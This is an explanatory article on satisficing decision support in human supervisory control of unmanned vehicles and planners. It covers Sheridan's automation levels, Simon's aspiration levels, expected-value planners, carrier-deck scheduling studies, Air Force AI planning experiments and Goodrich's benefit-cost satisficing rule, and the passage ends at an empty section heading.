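# Satisficing decision support in human supervisory control of autonomous systems

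## What is supervisory control, and what does it mean to satisfice in it?

In supervisory control, a person called the operator sets goals and intervenes occasionally while a computer runs a process. Satisficing decision support is software that helps the operator make a choice that is good enough for the task, even if it is not the one a formula ranks highest. Much of the research concerns unmanned vehicles, because armed forces want one operator to supervise several at once.

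Suppose one operator supervises four unmanned aircraft. Each must reach a series of targets, and each target has its own time window for arrival. A message comes in that changes one of the windows. The planner, the software that works out routes and timetables, displays a new schedule, and the operator has about a minute to accept, change or reject it. A minute is too short to compare it with every other schedule the four aircraft could fly, but the operator can check whether it gets them to their targets on time and keeps them clear of known threats.

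Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, described a simulator of much the same situation. Its operator supervised four armed unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) on a mission against enemy air defences. When an aircraft was running late, or too much work was about to come due at once, the operator could request a later time at a target. A request made fifteen minutes ahead was almost certain to be approved, but one made at the last moment had no chance. An operator who kept looking for a better schedule could therefore run out of time to get a workable one approved.

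### What the operator still decides

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define supervisory control as a process in which an operator interacts intermittently with a computer, receiving feedback from a task and sending commands to it through that computer. The definition goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer. In *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984), he drew supervisory control as two loops. The faster loop connects a computer and the machine, and the slower loop runs through a person who monitors the computer and changes its instructions.

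In the slower loop, the operator usually plans, instructs the computer, monitors what it does, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the outcome for the next round, in that order. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, takes this sequence from Sheridan's later writing. Sheridan's 1984 diagrams also included a separate decision aid, which answers the operator's questions and gives advice but does not command the machine. Sheridan compared it to an organisation's research staff, rather than the staff who give orders. The planner in the opening example does some advising and some commanding, since its advice becomes a command as soon as the operator accepts it.

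For a single aircraft, Cummings and Mitchell divide control into nested loops. Guidance, the innermost, keeps the aircraft in the air. Navigation keeps it on route, on schedule, and out of threat areas and no-fly zones. Mission and payload management, the outermost, serves the purpose of the flight by deciding where the sensors point, which targets matter and when to release a weapon. A person or computer must also monitor the health of the aircraft's systems throughout. If an inner loop fails, the loops outside it fail too. Hand-flying even one aircraft takes most of a person's attention, so one operator can supervise several only if the computer handles guidance entirely.

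In the simulator, the computer also handled most of the navigation, because the aircraft started with routes already in place and the operator changed waypoints only when something unexpected happened. Cummings and Mitchell varied the automation of mission management. Depending on the version of the aid, the operator either armed and fired the weapons or only watched the computer do so, but remained responsible for the timetable in every version.

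How many vehicles one person can manage depends heavily on which control loop the person is working in. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, ran simulator studies with experienced military drone operators. Five of them first monitored only the health of five aircraft, one screen at a time, against a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took about five minutes, and the operators could not imagine adding a sixth. Once the display flagged abnormal values and showed all the aircraft together, the check took two minutes, even with ten aircraft. Porat and colleagues concluded that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 aircraft with moderate automation but control the mission and payload of only three. Cummings and colleagues report a similar ceiling for missiles that fly themselves and need only occasional redirection. Performance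 fell when operators supervised 16 missiles instead of 8 or 12, with 13 or 14 observations in each condition. Companies now use one-to-many supervision in drone delivery and in remote assistance for driverless cars. The ratios from military simulators do not transfer to these services, where the workable number depends on how often a vehicle needs help and how long each case takes.

People often describe arrangements like these as having a "human in the loop". In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to extending the phrase to AI systems that make or recommend decisions in fields such as healthcare and finance. They accept that Sheridan's robots had a real loop, in which sensors sent information to a controller and instructions went back to the machine. Most decision systems have no such return path, and the phrase doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can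 step in or whether stepping in makes any difference. They also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This criticism partly applies to the operator with four aircraft. There is a loop, because the aircraft report back and follow instructions, but the operator also spends a minute judging a recommended schedule, and the loop doesn't show that a minute is enough.

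### Levels of automation

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their report became best known for its ten-step scale of how much of a decision the computer takes over. The table uses Chen and colleagues' version of the scale.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the operator decides and acts |
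| 2 | Offers the complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the operator |
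| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the operator |

According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never meant the scale as a guide to design. Designers have used it as one anyway. The scale also needs to be applied with some care, because a single system can be at several levels at once. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulator, guidance was fully automatic while the scheduling aid ranged from about level 1 to level 6.

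Levels 2 to 4 matter most for decision support because at these levels the computer prepares the options and the operator chooses. At level 2, the operator with four aircraft would see every schedule the planner could construct and would have to do all the comparing. At level 3, the planner might show three schedules, which are quicker to compare, but the operator depends on the planner not to have discarded the one they would have wanted. At level 4, the planner shows one schedule, which the operator can compare only with their own idea of what a schedule should achieve.

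Cummings and colleagues give the example of displays for assigning missiles to missions. One display, which they place at level 2, listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail, with light filtering. Another, at level 3, used a search algorithm to narrow the possibilities and showed the result graphically. Military users who tried early versions generally found the detailed display too much work. They also felt the graphical display left out too much to understand the problem fully.

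The four scheduling aids in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator show how loosely such labels can fit. The simplest was a table of times. The next, at roughly level 2, showed the same times on a coloured timeline, which made conflicts easier to see but did not lay out a set of options. The level 4 aid searched the timeline for moments when several aircraft would need the operator at once and recommended a change, such as a later time at one target. At level 6, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself after giving the operator up to 30 seconds to object.

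At level 5 the system acts only if the operator agrees, whereas at level 6 it acts unless the operator stops it. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a mode of each kind. In its automatic mode, operators had about 15 seconds to reject a launch, which Cummings and colleagues consider too little time to sort out false targets or tell friend from foe. Short deadlines also allow automation bias, in which people accept a computer's suggestion without looking for evidence against it.

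Computers at the same level of automation can pick the options they show in different ways. At level 3, for example, three schedules could be the ones that score highest under some formula, in which case they might be nearly identical, or they could be three quite different schedules that all meet the mission's goals.

### Scores, limits and trade-offs

A planner usually compares schedules by an objective function, a formula that turns each schedule into a single number. Take four invented schedules for the four aircraft, and suppose that only two attributes matter: the time to finish the mission and the risk of losing an aircraft. Less is better for both. Let the objective function be

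score = minutes + *w* × risk in percentage points,

where the planner prefers the lowest score. The weight *w* is an exchange rate. If *w* is 2, the formula treats one percentage point of risk as equal to two minutes of delay.

| Schedule | Minutes | Risk (%) | Score if *w* = 1 | Score if *w* = 2 | Score if *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 8 | **38** | 46 | 70 |
| B | 34 | 5 | 39 | **44** | 59 |
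| C | 42 | 3 | 45 | 48 | **57** |
| D | 40 | 6 | 46 | 52 | 70 |

The "best" schedule changes with the weight. A is best when *w* is below 1⅓, B when it is between 1⅓ and 4, and C when it is above 4. The aircraft are the same in every column, and only the weight somebody has given to risk differs.

No positive weight makes D the best option, because B is both faster and safer. The other three make up the Pareto set. An option belongs to this set if no other option is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. To choose B over A, or C over B, the operator has to give up some time for more safety. Finding the Pareto set requires no weights, but choosing within it requires some judgement about what matters.

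Unlike a weight, a constraint is a limit that a plan must respect, however well it does on other criteria. If the mission's rules allow a risk of at most 6 per cent, they rule out A, even for a planner with *w* = 1 that would otherwise have ranked it first.

### Simon's good-enough choice

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon asked what rational choice could mean for someone with limited information and limited ability to calculate. In the economic theory of the time, people assign a value to every possible outcome and then compute the best course of action. Simon found no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in choices of any complexity.

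Simon proposed a much cruder scale on which an outcome is either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, with the aspiration level as the boundary. Someone selling a house might regard any price above $15,000 as satisfactory. Simon considered the objection that a rational seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000. One of his answers was that the seller may never have both offers at once. If offers arrive one at a time and the seller must answer each before seeing the next, the seller only has to decide whether the current offer is high enough to accept.

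To satisfice, the chooser identifies a set of outcomes that would all be satisfactory, then looks for an action whose possible outcomes all lie inside that set. When alternatives come up in sequence, the chooser takes the first action that passes. When several attributes matter, each has its own aspiration level. An outcome is satisfactory when *V*ᵢ ≥ *k*ᵢ for every attribute *i*, where *V*ᵢ is the result on that attribute and *k*ᵢ is the level it must reach. The inequality is reversed for time and risk, where less is better. The chooser does not have to decide how many extra minutes a given reduction in risk would justify. Simon thought this important because he believed people generally lack a set of weights for comparing the different things they want.

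The rule is strict in requiring every possible outcome of the action to be satisfactory. A schedule would fail the rule if a change in the wind could make it miss one of its windows. Later writers defined "good enough" in other ways, some of them less strict.

Satisficing can greatly reduce the effort of a search. Simon tried it on two chess positions. Looking eight moves ahead for each player gives about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but he estimated roughly from his own play that he could examine fewer than 100 if he searched for a clearly won position instead of the best move. The same reasoning applies to a planner, and Simon himself made the connection through linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints. Finding a plan that meets all the constraints is one task, and finding the best such plan is another. If the pay-off only has to exceed a certain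 amount, that requirement becomes one more constraint, and the planner no longer has to find the best plan.

An aspiration level and a constraint have the same mathematical form, but in practice only the aspiration level can move. Simon suggested that aspiration levels rise when a person finds satisfactory options easily and fall when such options are hard to find. Lowering the level makes the search likely to end with an acceptable option, while raising it reduces the number of options that pass. A person can also respond to failure by searching more widely without lowering the standard, and Simon called people who do more of this more persistent. An operator who sees no schedule that meets every time window can ask the planner for more schedules or decide to tolerate one late arrival, but cannot accept a schedule that enters a no-fly zone.

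Simon showed that the house seller could calculate the right aspiration level. The lowest price they should accept today equals the price they can expect to get if they turn today's offers down and keep choosing well. But calculating it requires the probabilities of all future offers, which is far more information than the seller needs to compare one offer with a fixed price. Simon's ordinary seller starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. In 1956 Simon named this kind of behaviour "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

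### Three uses of one word

Simon was writing about a person making a choice. In supervisory control, "satisficing" can describe the person, the planner, or the designer who decided how person and planner should work together.

Operators satisfice when they take an option because it meets a standard, and there is some evidence that they do so under time pressure. Chen and colleagues describe two examples. In a study by Mosier and others, airline pilots short of time relied on the most prominent cues and ignored the rest, which made their decisions quicker but less accurate. In an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, participants who had to redirect a missile towards a new target often picked one that was not the best available but was sufficient to complete the mission. Unlike the pilots, they gave up only some quality that the mission did not need.

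A planner satisfices when its search stops at the first schedule that meets all the requirements. That schedule may still not suit the operator. A planner that falls short of the optimum does not necessarily satisfice in Simon's sense, because it may never have tested its result against a standard for the whole mission. For example, the level 4 aid in Cummings and Mitchell's simulator would recommend a change that cleared one busy moment without considering the mission's wider objectives, and the change could create a new conflict later in the schedule.

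The third use, goal-satisfying support, is defined by the aid's purpose, which is to help the operator reach an option that meets the mission's stated goals. The software inside the aid may well be an optimiser. In the two-attribute example, a planner could compute the best schedule under several different weightings and let the operator choose among the results, A, B and C. In 1984, Sheridan reported a related idea, a "satisficing" technique for studying how people controlling a vehicle work out what they want and balance several objectives. Charny and Sheridan (1986) then used the word in the title of a report, *Satisficing Decision-Making in Supervisory Control*.

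The three can differ even in a case as small as the four schedules. Suppose the goals are to finish within 45 minutes at a risk of no more than 6 per cent. B, C and D all qualify. A planner that constructs D first and stops there has satisficed, and so has an operator who sees that D meets both goals and accepts it. The mission's goals are met, but B would have been six minutes faster and slightly safer, and choosing it would have taken the operator no extra effort. A designer has to decide whether the aid should keep searching long enough to find B, and whether it should interrupt an operator who is already content with D.

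## Why not have the computer find the best plan?

A planner that always searched until it found the highest-scoring schedule would never leave an operator with D when B was available, so aiming for an acceptable plan instead needs a justification. The usual argument has three premises, each true up to a point: a planner optimises only what its designers wrote down, nobody can write down everything the operator wants, and there is no agreed way to weigh goals such as speed and safety against each other.

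### What the planner leaves out

An automated planner compares schedules only on the quantities in its objective function and constraints, so it can miss factors that a person would consider. In an example from MIT News, the person in charge of an aircraft carrier's deck may notice that a pilot with a history of shaky landings is due to land, and move that pilot up the order to leave time for a second attempt. A formula that counts only minutes would not score the new order any higher.

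The US Air Force ran into the same difficulty in 2025 during DASH, a series of experiments that tested AI planning tools on problems for a planning staff rather than for one operator with several drones. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the tools in the second experiment produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the computer's plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude described the errors as subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather, and a hurried reviewer could easily miss them.

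The obvious reply is that designers can add the missing quantity. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, a single algorithm change would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The software was also as accurate as people after only two weeks of development, according to the same account, so the human planners were evidently making mistakes too. An omission that designers know about and can easily fix is no reason to give up on finding the best plan.

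Some omissions are hard to fix. One planner for aircraft carrier decks used average arrival times for crew members because modelling each person's movements would have been too slow for real-time use. Designers also can't add a factor that nobody has noticed. The premise is therefore strongest for large problems and new situations. For a routine problem that designers have studied for years, the highest-scoring plan may well be the right one to use.

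### Asking the operator for a formula

Designers could also ask the operator what matters. A utility function is a formula that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. If a planner used the operator's utility function as its objective function, the best-scoring plan would be the one the operator liked most.

Charny and Sheridan gave three reasons why this is impractical. Working out the function takes a long time, especially when there are many attributes, and an operator may have to decide quickly. People may also have no clear preferences among options far from the best one, and nobody knows which options those are until the best one is found. Finally, an operator's preferences change over the long time it takes to learn about a complex process, so the function may stop fitting them within a month.

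Their evidence on the first point came from a trial with only two people and no statistical test. Before using an experimental decision aid called GraMAD, both participants chose the option they preferred from each of a series of pairs, a standard way to work out a utility function. Each option had five attributes. After about twenty pairs, the participants lost interest and began to complain of tiredness and eye strain. They ignored the coloured bars on the screen and compared the numbers one attribute at a time. Practical methods need answers for only a fraction of the 4,950 pairs in a set of 100 options, roughly the size in the trial, but twenty answers are still few for a function of five attributes.

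The trial also produced evidence in favor of having the computer find the best plan, because participants often made up their own formulas. When planning an election tour, one participant considered only television time and the combined number of Democrats and independents. In a sales promotion problem, the same person divided the total value of the coupons by the total time spent. A designer could have discovered either rule by asking, and a computer could have applied it. The result counts against weighted sums more than against utility functions, since no fixed set of weights ranks options in the same order as a ratio does.

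A planner can also learn preferences without asking questions. Researchers have built one for aircraft carrier decks that learns from recorded expert decisions, and its choices came close to those of the experts. This avoids tedious questioning, but the recordings only show what the experts wanted in situations they had already met. How much that matters depends on how fast preferences drift. Charny and Sheridan asserted that preferences drift but did not measure how fast. A commander could avoid the drift by imposing one formula on every operator, but would then have to decide what to include in it.

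### Minutes against danger

Charny and Sheridan illustrate the third premise with a crop duster. The planner divides the map into squares, and a route is a chain of squares that starts and ends at the base. Each square adds danger, from trees for example, and value from the dusting. Each move between squares uses fuel and time. Charny and Sheridan treat these four attributes as having no common unit. To add them up, somebody would have to decide, for example, how many litres of fuel a given chance of hitting a tree is worth.

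A critic can answer that anyone who chooses a route has used an exchange rate, whether or not they state it. In the example of the four schedules, an operator who picks A gives risk a low weight, and one who picks C gives it a high weight. On this view, an operator who flew that mission twice and picked A the first time and C the second would have used two different rates.

| Choices | Total minutes | Total risk (percentage points) |
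|---|---|---|
| A, then C | 30 + 42 = 72 | 8 + 3 = 11 |
| B both times | 34 + 34 = 68 | 5 + 5 = 10 |

A and C both belong to the Pareto set, so neither choice looks foolish, but flying B twice would have been faster and safer. Aspiration levels would not necessarily prevent this loss, because every schedule in the example meets a standard of at most 45 minutes and at most 8 per cent risk.

This objection is serious, but it depends on a minute being worth the same on both days. If a target's time window was about to close during the first mission and there was no hurry during the second, the operator had good reason to change the rate. The premise is easier to defend as the narrower claim that no single rate suits every mission.

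Sometimes two people with different aims share the decision. *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning* (2026) compared algorithms that plan drone routes for two decision-makers, each with several objectives. A standard method gave no preference to routes in both parties' Pareto sets. Algorithms designed for two parties found more routes that were good for both, and did significantly better over six test cases. Without an exchange rate between one party's goals and the other's, there is no single best plan, but these algorithms can still optimise because they don't need that rate.

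### How much does a good plan give up?

Researchers can measure the loss with the US Naval Research Laboratory's SCOUT simulator. The operator sends three unmanned aircraft to search for targets. Each target has a point value, a search area and a deadline. If an aircraft has time to search 55 per cent of the area around a 1,000-point target, the planner gives that target an expected value of 550 points, although the operator will receive either 1,000 points or none. The planner ranks plans by their total expected value.

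The laboratory's researchers compared two scenarios with the same targets but different starting positions for the aircraft. In the dispersed scenario, where the aircraft start far apart, the best plan scores 1,635 points and the tenth-best scores 1,267, or 22.5 per cent less. The standard deviation of the top ten scores, a measure of their spread, is 127 points. In the clustered scenario, where the aircraft start close together, it is only 57 points. If the scores fall away in the same pattern, the tenth-best plan is about 165 points behind the best, compared with 368 in the dispersed scenario.

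The clustered scenario has a flat optimum, meaning that several plans score almost as well as the best. This makes choosing harder, because fewer plans are obviously bad and the operator has to compare plans with similar scores. When the aircraft are dispersed, the operator can immediately discard any plan that sends one across the map to a target that already has two other aircraft nearby. But when scores are similar, choosing the wrong plan also loses fewer points. An operator who spends several minutes looking for another 50 points could lose more than that if a deadline passes in the meantime. SCOUT operators also have messages to answer. In an experiment with twenty volunteers, requests came as often as every 15 seconds in the hardest blocks, and errors increased with the workload. The researchers suggested the spread of the top scores as a measure of difficulty, but had not yet tested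 whether it predicts how long people take to decide.

Luck can easily hide a small difference in expected value. A single 500-point target with an even chance of being found has a standard deviation of 250 points, so a plan that is 50 points worse on average will often do better in a single mission. The ranking also covers only the targets in the planner's data. When a new target appears, an aircraft on the second-best plan may be closer to it. And if the top scores are 20 points apart, a factor that the operator knows about but the planner leaves out has to be worth only slightly more than 20 points to change the order.

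The tenth plan in the dispersed scenario is still unattractive. Choosing it gives up more than a fifth of the expected points, and an operator who could get the best plan by pressing a button would need a good reason not to do so.

However, the best plan is not always available in time. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) compared a fast planner for teams of robots with an exact solver. The fast planner's routes were about 24 per cent longer than the best ones with 9 tasks, and about 17 per cent longer with 12. It took less than a tenth of a second, while the exact solver took between 4 and 33 seconds, so an operator with a minute to decide could have waited for the shorter routes. With 15 or more tasks, the exact solver reached its ten-minute limit without certifying a best plan.

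### The best plan changes with attitude to risk

SCOUT's expected values are neutral about risk. A half chance of 500 points counts the same as a certain 250. To allow for operators who feel differently, the researchers proposed a "perceived value" for each target:

PV = V × min(TD / (TS × R), 1)

*V* is the target's point value, *TD* is the time available to search before the deadline, *TS* is the time a complete search would take, and *R* reflects the operator's attitude to risk. The "min" caps a target's contribution at its full value. When *R* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. *R* is higher for cautious operators and lower for those willing to take risks.

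Suppose an aircraft can pursue only one of two targets. The first is worth 500 points, but the aircraft has time for only half the search. The second is worth 200 points, and the aircraft has twice as much time as the search needs.

| *R* | First target (500 points) | Second target (200 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **500** | 200 |
| 1 | **250** | 200 |
| 1.4 | 179 | **200** |

The recommendation switches at *R* = 1.25. The second target keeps its full value at *R* = 1.4 because its search would still fit before the deadline even if it took 1.4 times as long. If the time available only just covered the search, the aircraft would still be certain to find the second target, but *R* = 1.4 would reduce its perceived value to 143 and the first target would still be recommended. When no target has spare time, any *R* above 1 divides every value by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.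 A cautious operator could then raise *R*, get the same recommendation, and wrongly conclude that it was the cautious choice.

So when *R* is above 1, it measures how much spare time the operator wants, which is not quite the same as a dislike of gambling. An operator who prefers a sure 200 points to an even chance of 500 cannot always find a value of *R* that makes the formula rank the sure 200 higher.

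Leaving *R* at 1 makes sense if the operator makes this choice hundreds of times and only the total matters, because taking the safer target loses an average of 50 points each time. Caution makes more sense if the mission fails with fewer than 200 points, because the second target always meets that requirement and the first does so only half the time. If the mission needs 300 points, only the first target can succeed. The aircraft and the targets are the same in each case, so the planner cannot work out the right attitude to risk from them.

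### Rules of thumb on the carrier deck

*Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues, 2013) tested an optimiser against the rules that experienced people use on an aircraft carrier's flight deck. Deck supervisors replanned launches and landings without computer support, and the US Navy had never written their methods down. The researchers consulted more than two dozen experienced naval personnel and arrived at nine rules. These included changing the schedule as little as possible, sharing the work evenly around the deck, and saving time only where it did not endanger anyone.

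The optimiser was an integer linear program, which searches for the best combination of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a given aircraft starts a given task at a given time. Its objective function added up the completion times of all tasks, with more weight on high-priority aircraft. To keep up with events, it stopped after half a second once it had a workable plan. On average its plans scored within 2.13 per cent of the exact optimum in the hardest scenario and closer in the other two.

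The team ran three simulated emergencies 30 times under each method, with one operator doing the replanning. They counted a difference as significant only at *p* < 0.002, to allow for the number of comparisons. The expert rules did better on 11 of 17 measures and the optimiser on 3. The other 3 showed no significant difference. On total mission time, each method did better in one scenario and they tied in the third. Where one method did better, the difference was only about a minute in missions that lasted 46 to 56 minutes.

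In the first scenario, a launch catapult failed. Both methods divided the waiting aircraft between the two remaining catapults, but the optimiser's plans required more work from the crew, though only about a minute per person. Ryan and colleagues attributed the extra work to the optimiser's use of average crew arrival times.

The second scenario had 20 aircraft returning to land, one of them leaking fuel. Following the rules, the operator moved that aircraft up 11 places in the landing order, while the optimiser moved it up one. The optimiser finished the mission in 54.4 minutes, against 55.5 for the operator, but left the leaking aircraft a smaller safety margin. Ryan and colleagues saw no serious loss of safety and suggested that the experts may be more cautious than necessary. That may be true of the simulated failures, but the experts' caution also protects against accidents too rare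 to show up in 30 runs.

In the third scenario, a fuel leak coincided with an urgent request to launch two more aircraft. The rules put the leaking aircraft first and moved the ones ahead of it back one place. The optimiser changed the position of almost every aircraft but moved the leaking one forward only one place. Each change added a little time, which the optimiser's formula did not include, and the mission took 47.2 minutes instead of 45.9. The optimiser's plan still landed the leaking aircraft with enough fuel. Searching for the exact optimum would have improved the score by about 2 per cent at most, and the formula would still have left out the time added by each change.

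The score of 11 to 3 is less decisive than it looks. Several of the measures overlap, such as the time aircraft are active and the time they spend taxiing. The 30 runs differed because the simulator randomly varied the length of each task, so they don't show how much results would vary between operators. The simulator was based largely on interviews and observation, and although naval staff reviewed it, nobody could check it against detailed records. If the experts were wrong about how a deck works, the simulator could have contained the same mistake and made their rules look better than they are.

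### Where the computer does better

People do reasonably well at some planning problems on their own. One is the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) collected an average of 139 human tours for each map. The tours averaged less than 11 per cent longer than the shortest possible, and the best were within 0.3 per cent of it. But even a gap of 11 per cent is a good reason to let a computer draw the route here, because there is only one route to plan and one clear objective. Nobody has to weigh danger against fuel, and the formula includes everything that matters.

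The computer's lead was much larger in the third DASH experiment, held in autumn 2025, which used a messier task. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain and AI tools planned responses to problems such as a damaged air base. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. The tools took less than a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes. Henley's account, which the Air Force published, gives neither the number of participants nor a statistical test.

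Some of that gap came from how the Air Force set up the experiment. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, said the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which participants struggled to remember under pressure. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written material so its software could use it. An operator in the middle of a mission could not count on having data and documents prepared so thoroughly.

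The Air Force judged the plans by whether they would work, not by how close they were to optimal, so the computer's lead was in producing acceptable plans. One participant told Henley that some of the output was "about 80% solutions", which gave the team something to build on. A follow-up experiment in May 2026 combined several tools in one workflow. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), one air battle manager estimated that the team could complete five or six taskings in the time it had needed for one. The Air Force was still analysing the data in July.

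## How can "good enough" be defined exactly?

The Air Force counted a plan as good enough if it was viable and tactically valid, which leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment. Software needs a numerical rule. Researchers have proposed several, which differ mainly in whether they compare an option with a fixed standard, with its own drawbacks, or with the other available options.

### A fixed standard

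The simplest exact rule comes from Mihajlo Mesarovic and Yasuhiko Takahara, systems theorists who developed a mathematical version of Simon's aspiration levels in the early 1970s. Goodrich, Stirling and Boer (1999), in *Satisficing Revisited*, summarise it as follows. An option *u* is good enough if

*v*(*u*, *θ*) ≥ *α*(*θ*) for every feasible state *θ*.

Here *v* is the value of the outcome, *θ* is the state of the world, which the chooser does not control, and *α*(*θ*) is the aspiration level in that state, which is the same for every option. Suppose a search route covers 60 per cent of an area in still air and 48 per cent in a strong wind. If the aspiration level is 50 per cent in both states, the route fails because a strong wind is possible. If the commander would accept 45 per cent in a strong wind and sets the level for that state accordingly, the route passes.

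The same formula covers several attributes if *θ* ranges over attributes instead of states. A route must then reach one level for coverage and another for risk, as in Simon's original rule. Adding a state or attribute can shrink the satisficing set (the options that pass) but never enlarge it. Goodrich and colleagues point out that this makes the search longer, but an option that passes is likely to stay usable in many circumstances. The rule also ignores how likely each state is, so one very unlikely storm can rule out every route. Somebody therefore has to decide which states count as feasible.

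### Benefit against cost

Under a fixed threshold, a dangerous route and a safe one need the same coverage. Goodrich and colleagues let the threshold depend on the option. In a known state *θ*, their satisficing set is

*S*(*b*) = all options *u* for which *μ*ₐ(*u*, *θ*) ≥ *b* × *μ*ₗ(*u*, *θ*).

*μ*ₐ is "accuracy", meaning how well the option serves the goal, and *μ*ₗ is "liability", meaning the fuel it uses, the danger it brings or anything else undesirable about it. The number *b* sets how much accuracy an option needs per unit of liability. The older rule, a fixed threshold, is the special case in which the right-hand side is the same for every option.

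The idea of keeping two separate scores comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who studied how people decide what to believe. A detective who keeps every suspect on the list can never wrongly clear the culprit, but learns nothing. In Levi's theory, an inquirer rejects a hypothesis when the information gained by rejecting it outweighs the support for it, and keeps the rest. This usually leaves a set of serious possibilities, a feature that Goodrich and colleagues carried over to practical choices.

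The table shows five invented search routes for one aircraft. A route's benefit is its coverage, the share of the area searched, and its cost is its risk, the chance of losing the aircraft. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, written here as percentages.

| Route | Coverage | Risk | Coverage needed if *b* = 1 | Coverage needed if *b* = 2 | Coverage at least 50, risk at most 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
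| P | 40 | 10 | 10: passes | 20: passes | Fails on coverage |
| Q | 60 | 28 | 28: passes | 56: passes | Passes |
| R | 90 | 40 | 40: passes | 80: passes | Fails on risk |
| S | 55 | 35 | 35: passes | 70: fails | Fails on risk |
| T | 95 | 80 | 80: passes | 160: fails | Fails on risk |

With *b* = 2, the benefit-cost rule accepts P, Q and R. It rejects T, which would need 160 per cent coverage to justify its risk. With *b* = 1, it accepts all five, including S, even though Q covers more than S at less risk.

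The rule sets no minimum coverage. P passes with *b* = 2 although it leaves most of the area unsearched. An aircraft that stays at its base passes for every value of *b* because its coverage and risk are both zero, and equality is enough to pass. The rule also compares only totals. T passes with *b* = 1 because 95 is more than 80, but it adds 5 points of coverage and 40 points of risk compared with R.

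The fixed thresholds avoid both problems here and need no exchange rate between coverage and risk. But they cut off abruptly, rejecting R for being 10 points over the risk limit even though it covers 1.5 times as much area as Q. Raising the limit to 40 would admit R, but also S. A designer could combine the two rules by requiring at least the 50 per cent coverage that the mission needs and then applying *b* = 2. Q and R would pass.

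The number *b* also sets a trade-off between coverage and risk. With *b* = 2, a route must provide at least two points of coverage per point of risk on average. People who cannot agree on weights for an objective function will not easily agree on *b* either. But they can be less precise about it, because *b* only separates acceptable routes from unacceptable ones. Any value from 1.6 to 2.1 accepts the same three routes.

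### Keeping a plan until it fails

Goodrich and colleagues introduce their rule with the familiar experience of a driver who has followed a slower car for some time on a nearly empty road, then suddenly realises that overtaking would be easy. Overtaking was better all along, but few people would call the driver irrational, since following was safe and still led to the destination. Under the rule, following was satisficing, so the driver did not have to look for an alternative.

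This leads to a switching rule, under which the present behaviour continues as long as it is in the satisficing set for the current state. If it drops out, it is replaced by any behaviour in the set. Suppose an aircraft is flying route Q with *b* = 2, and a newly detected threat raises the risk from 28 to 30 per cent. Q now needs 60 per cent coverage to pass and has exactly that, so the aircraft stays on it. If the risk rises to 35 per cent, Q would need 70 per cent, and the planner has to propose another route.

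The switching rule suits an operator with several vehicles, because a plan that still works requires no attention. It also resembles the carrier crews' habit of changing the schedule as little as possible. The drawback, as in the driving example, is that the operator may stay behind the slow car for a long time.

Goodrich and colleagues tested whether the rule fits drivers' behavior in a driving simulator with cruise control switched on. At random intervals another car cut in, and the participant had to judge whether the cruise control could handle it. The researchers estimated the benefit curve from how quickly the gap was closing in situations the drivers tolerated, and the cost curve from the time gap to the car ahead when drivers started to brake. With these curves, the rule predicts that drivers will brake when benefit falls below *b* times cost.

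| *b* | Samples misclassified (%) | False braking (%) | Missed braking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 0.53 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 4.9 |

The higher value results in more mistakes in total but fewer missed moments when drivers braked. A designer of automatic braking might well prefer it, depending on how much worse a missed braking is than a false alarm. In fifty further trials with professional drivers on a test track, the rule produced one false alarm and no missed brakings.

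These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers fitted the curves and *b* to the same trials they then classified. They also don't report how many drivers took part. The experiment shows that two curves and one number can describe when people brake, but not that drivers mentally weigh benefit against cost, since other formulas using the same two measurements might fit as well.

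In *Brake Initiation and Braking Dynamics*, Goodrich, Boer and Inoue used the satisficing rule only to model when a driver switches tasks. They used a predictive controller to model how the driver then carries out the new task.

### Strong satisficing

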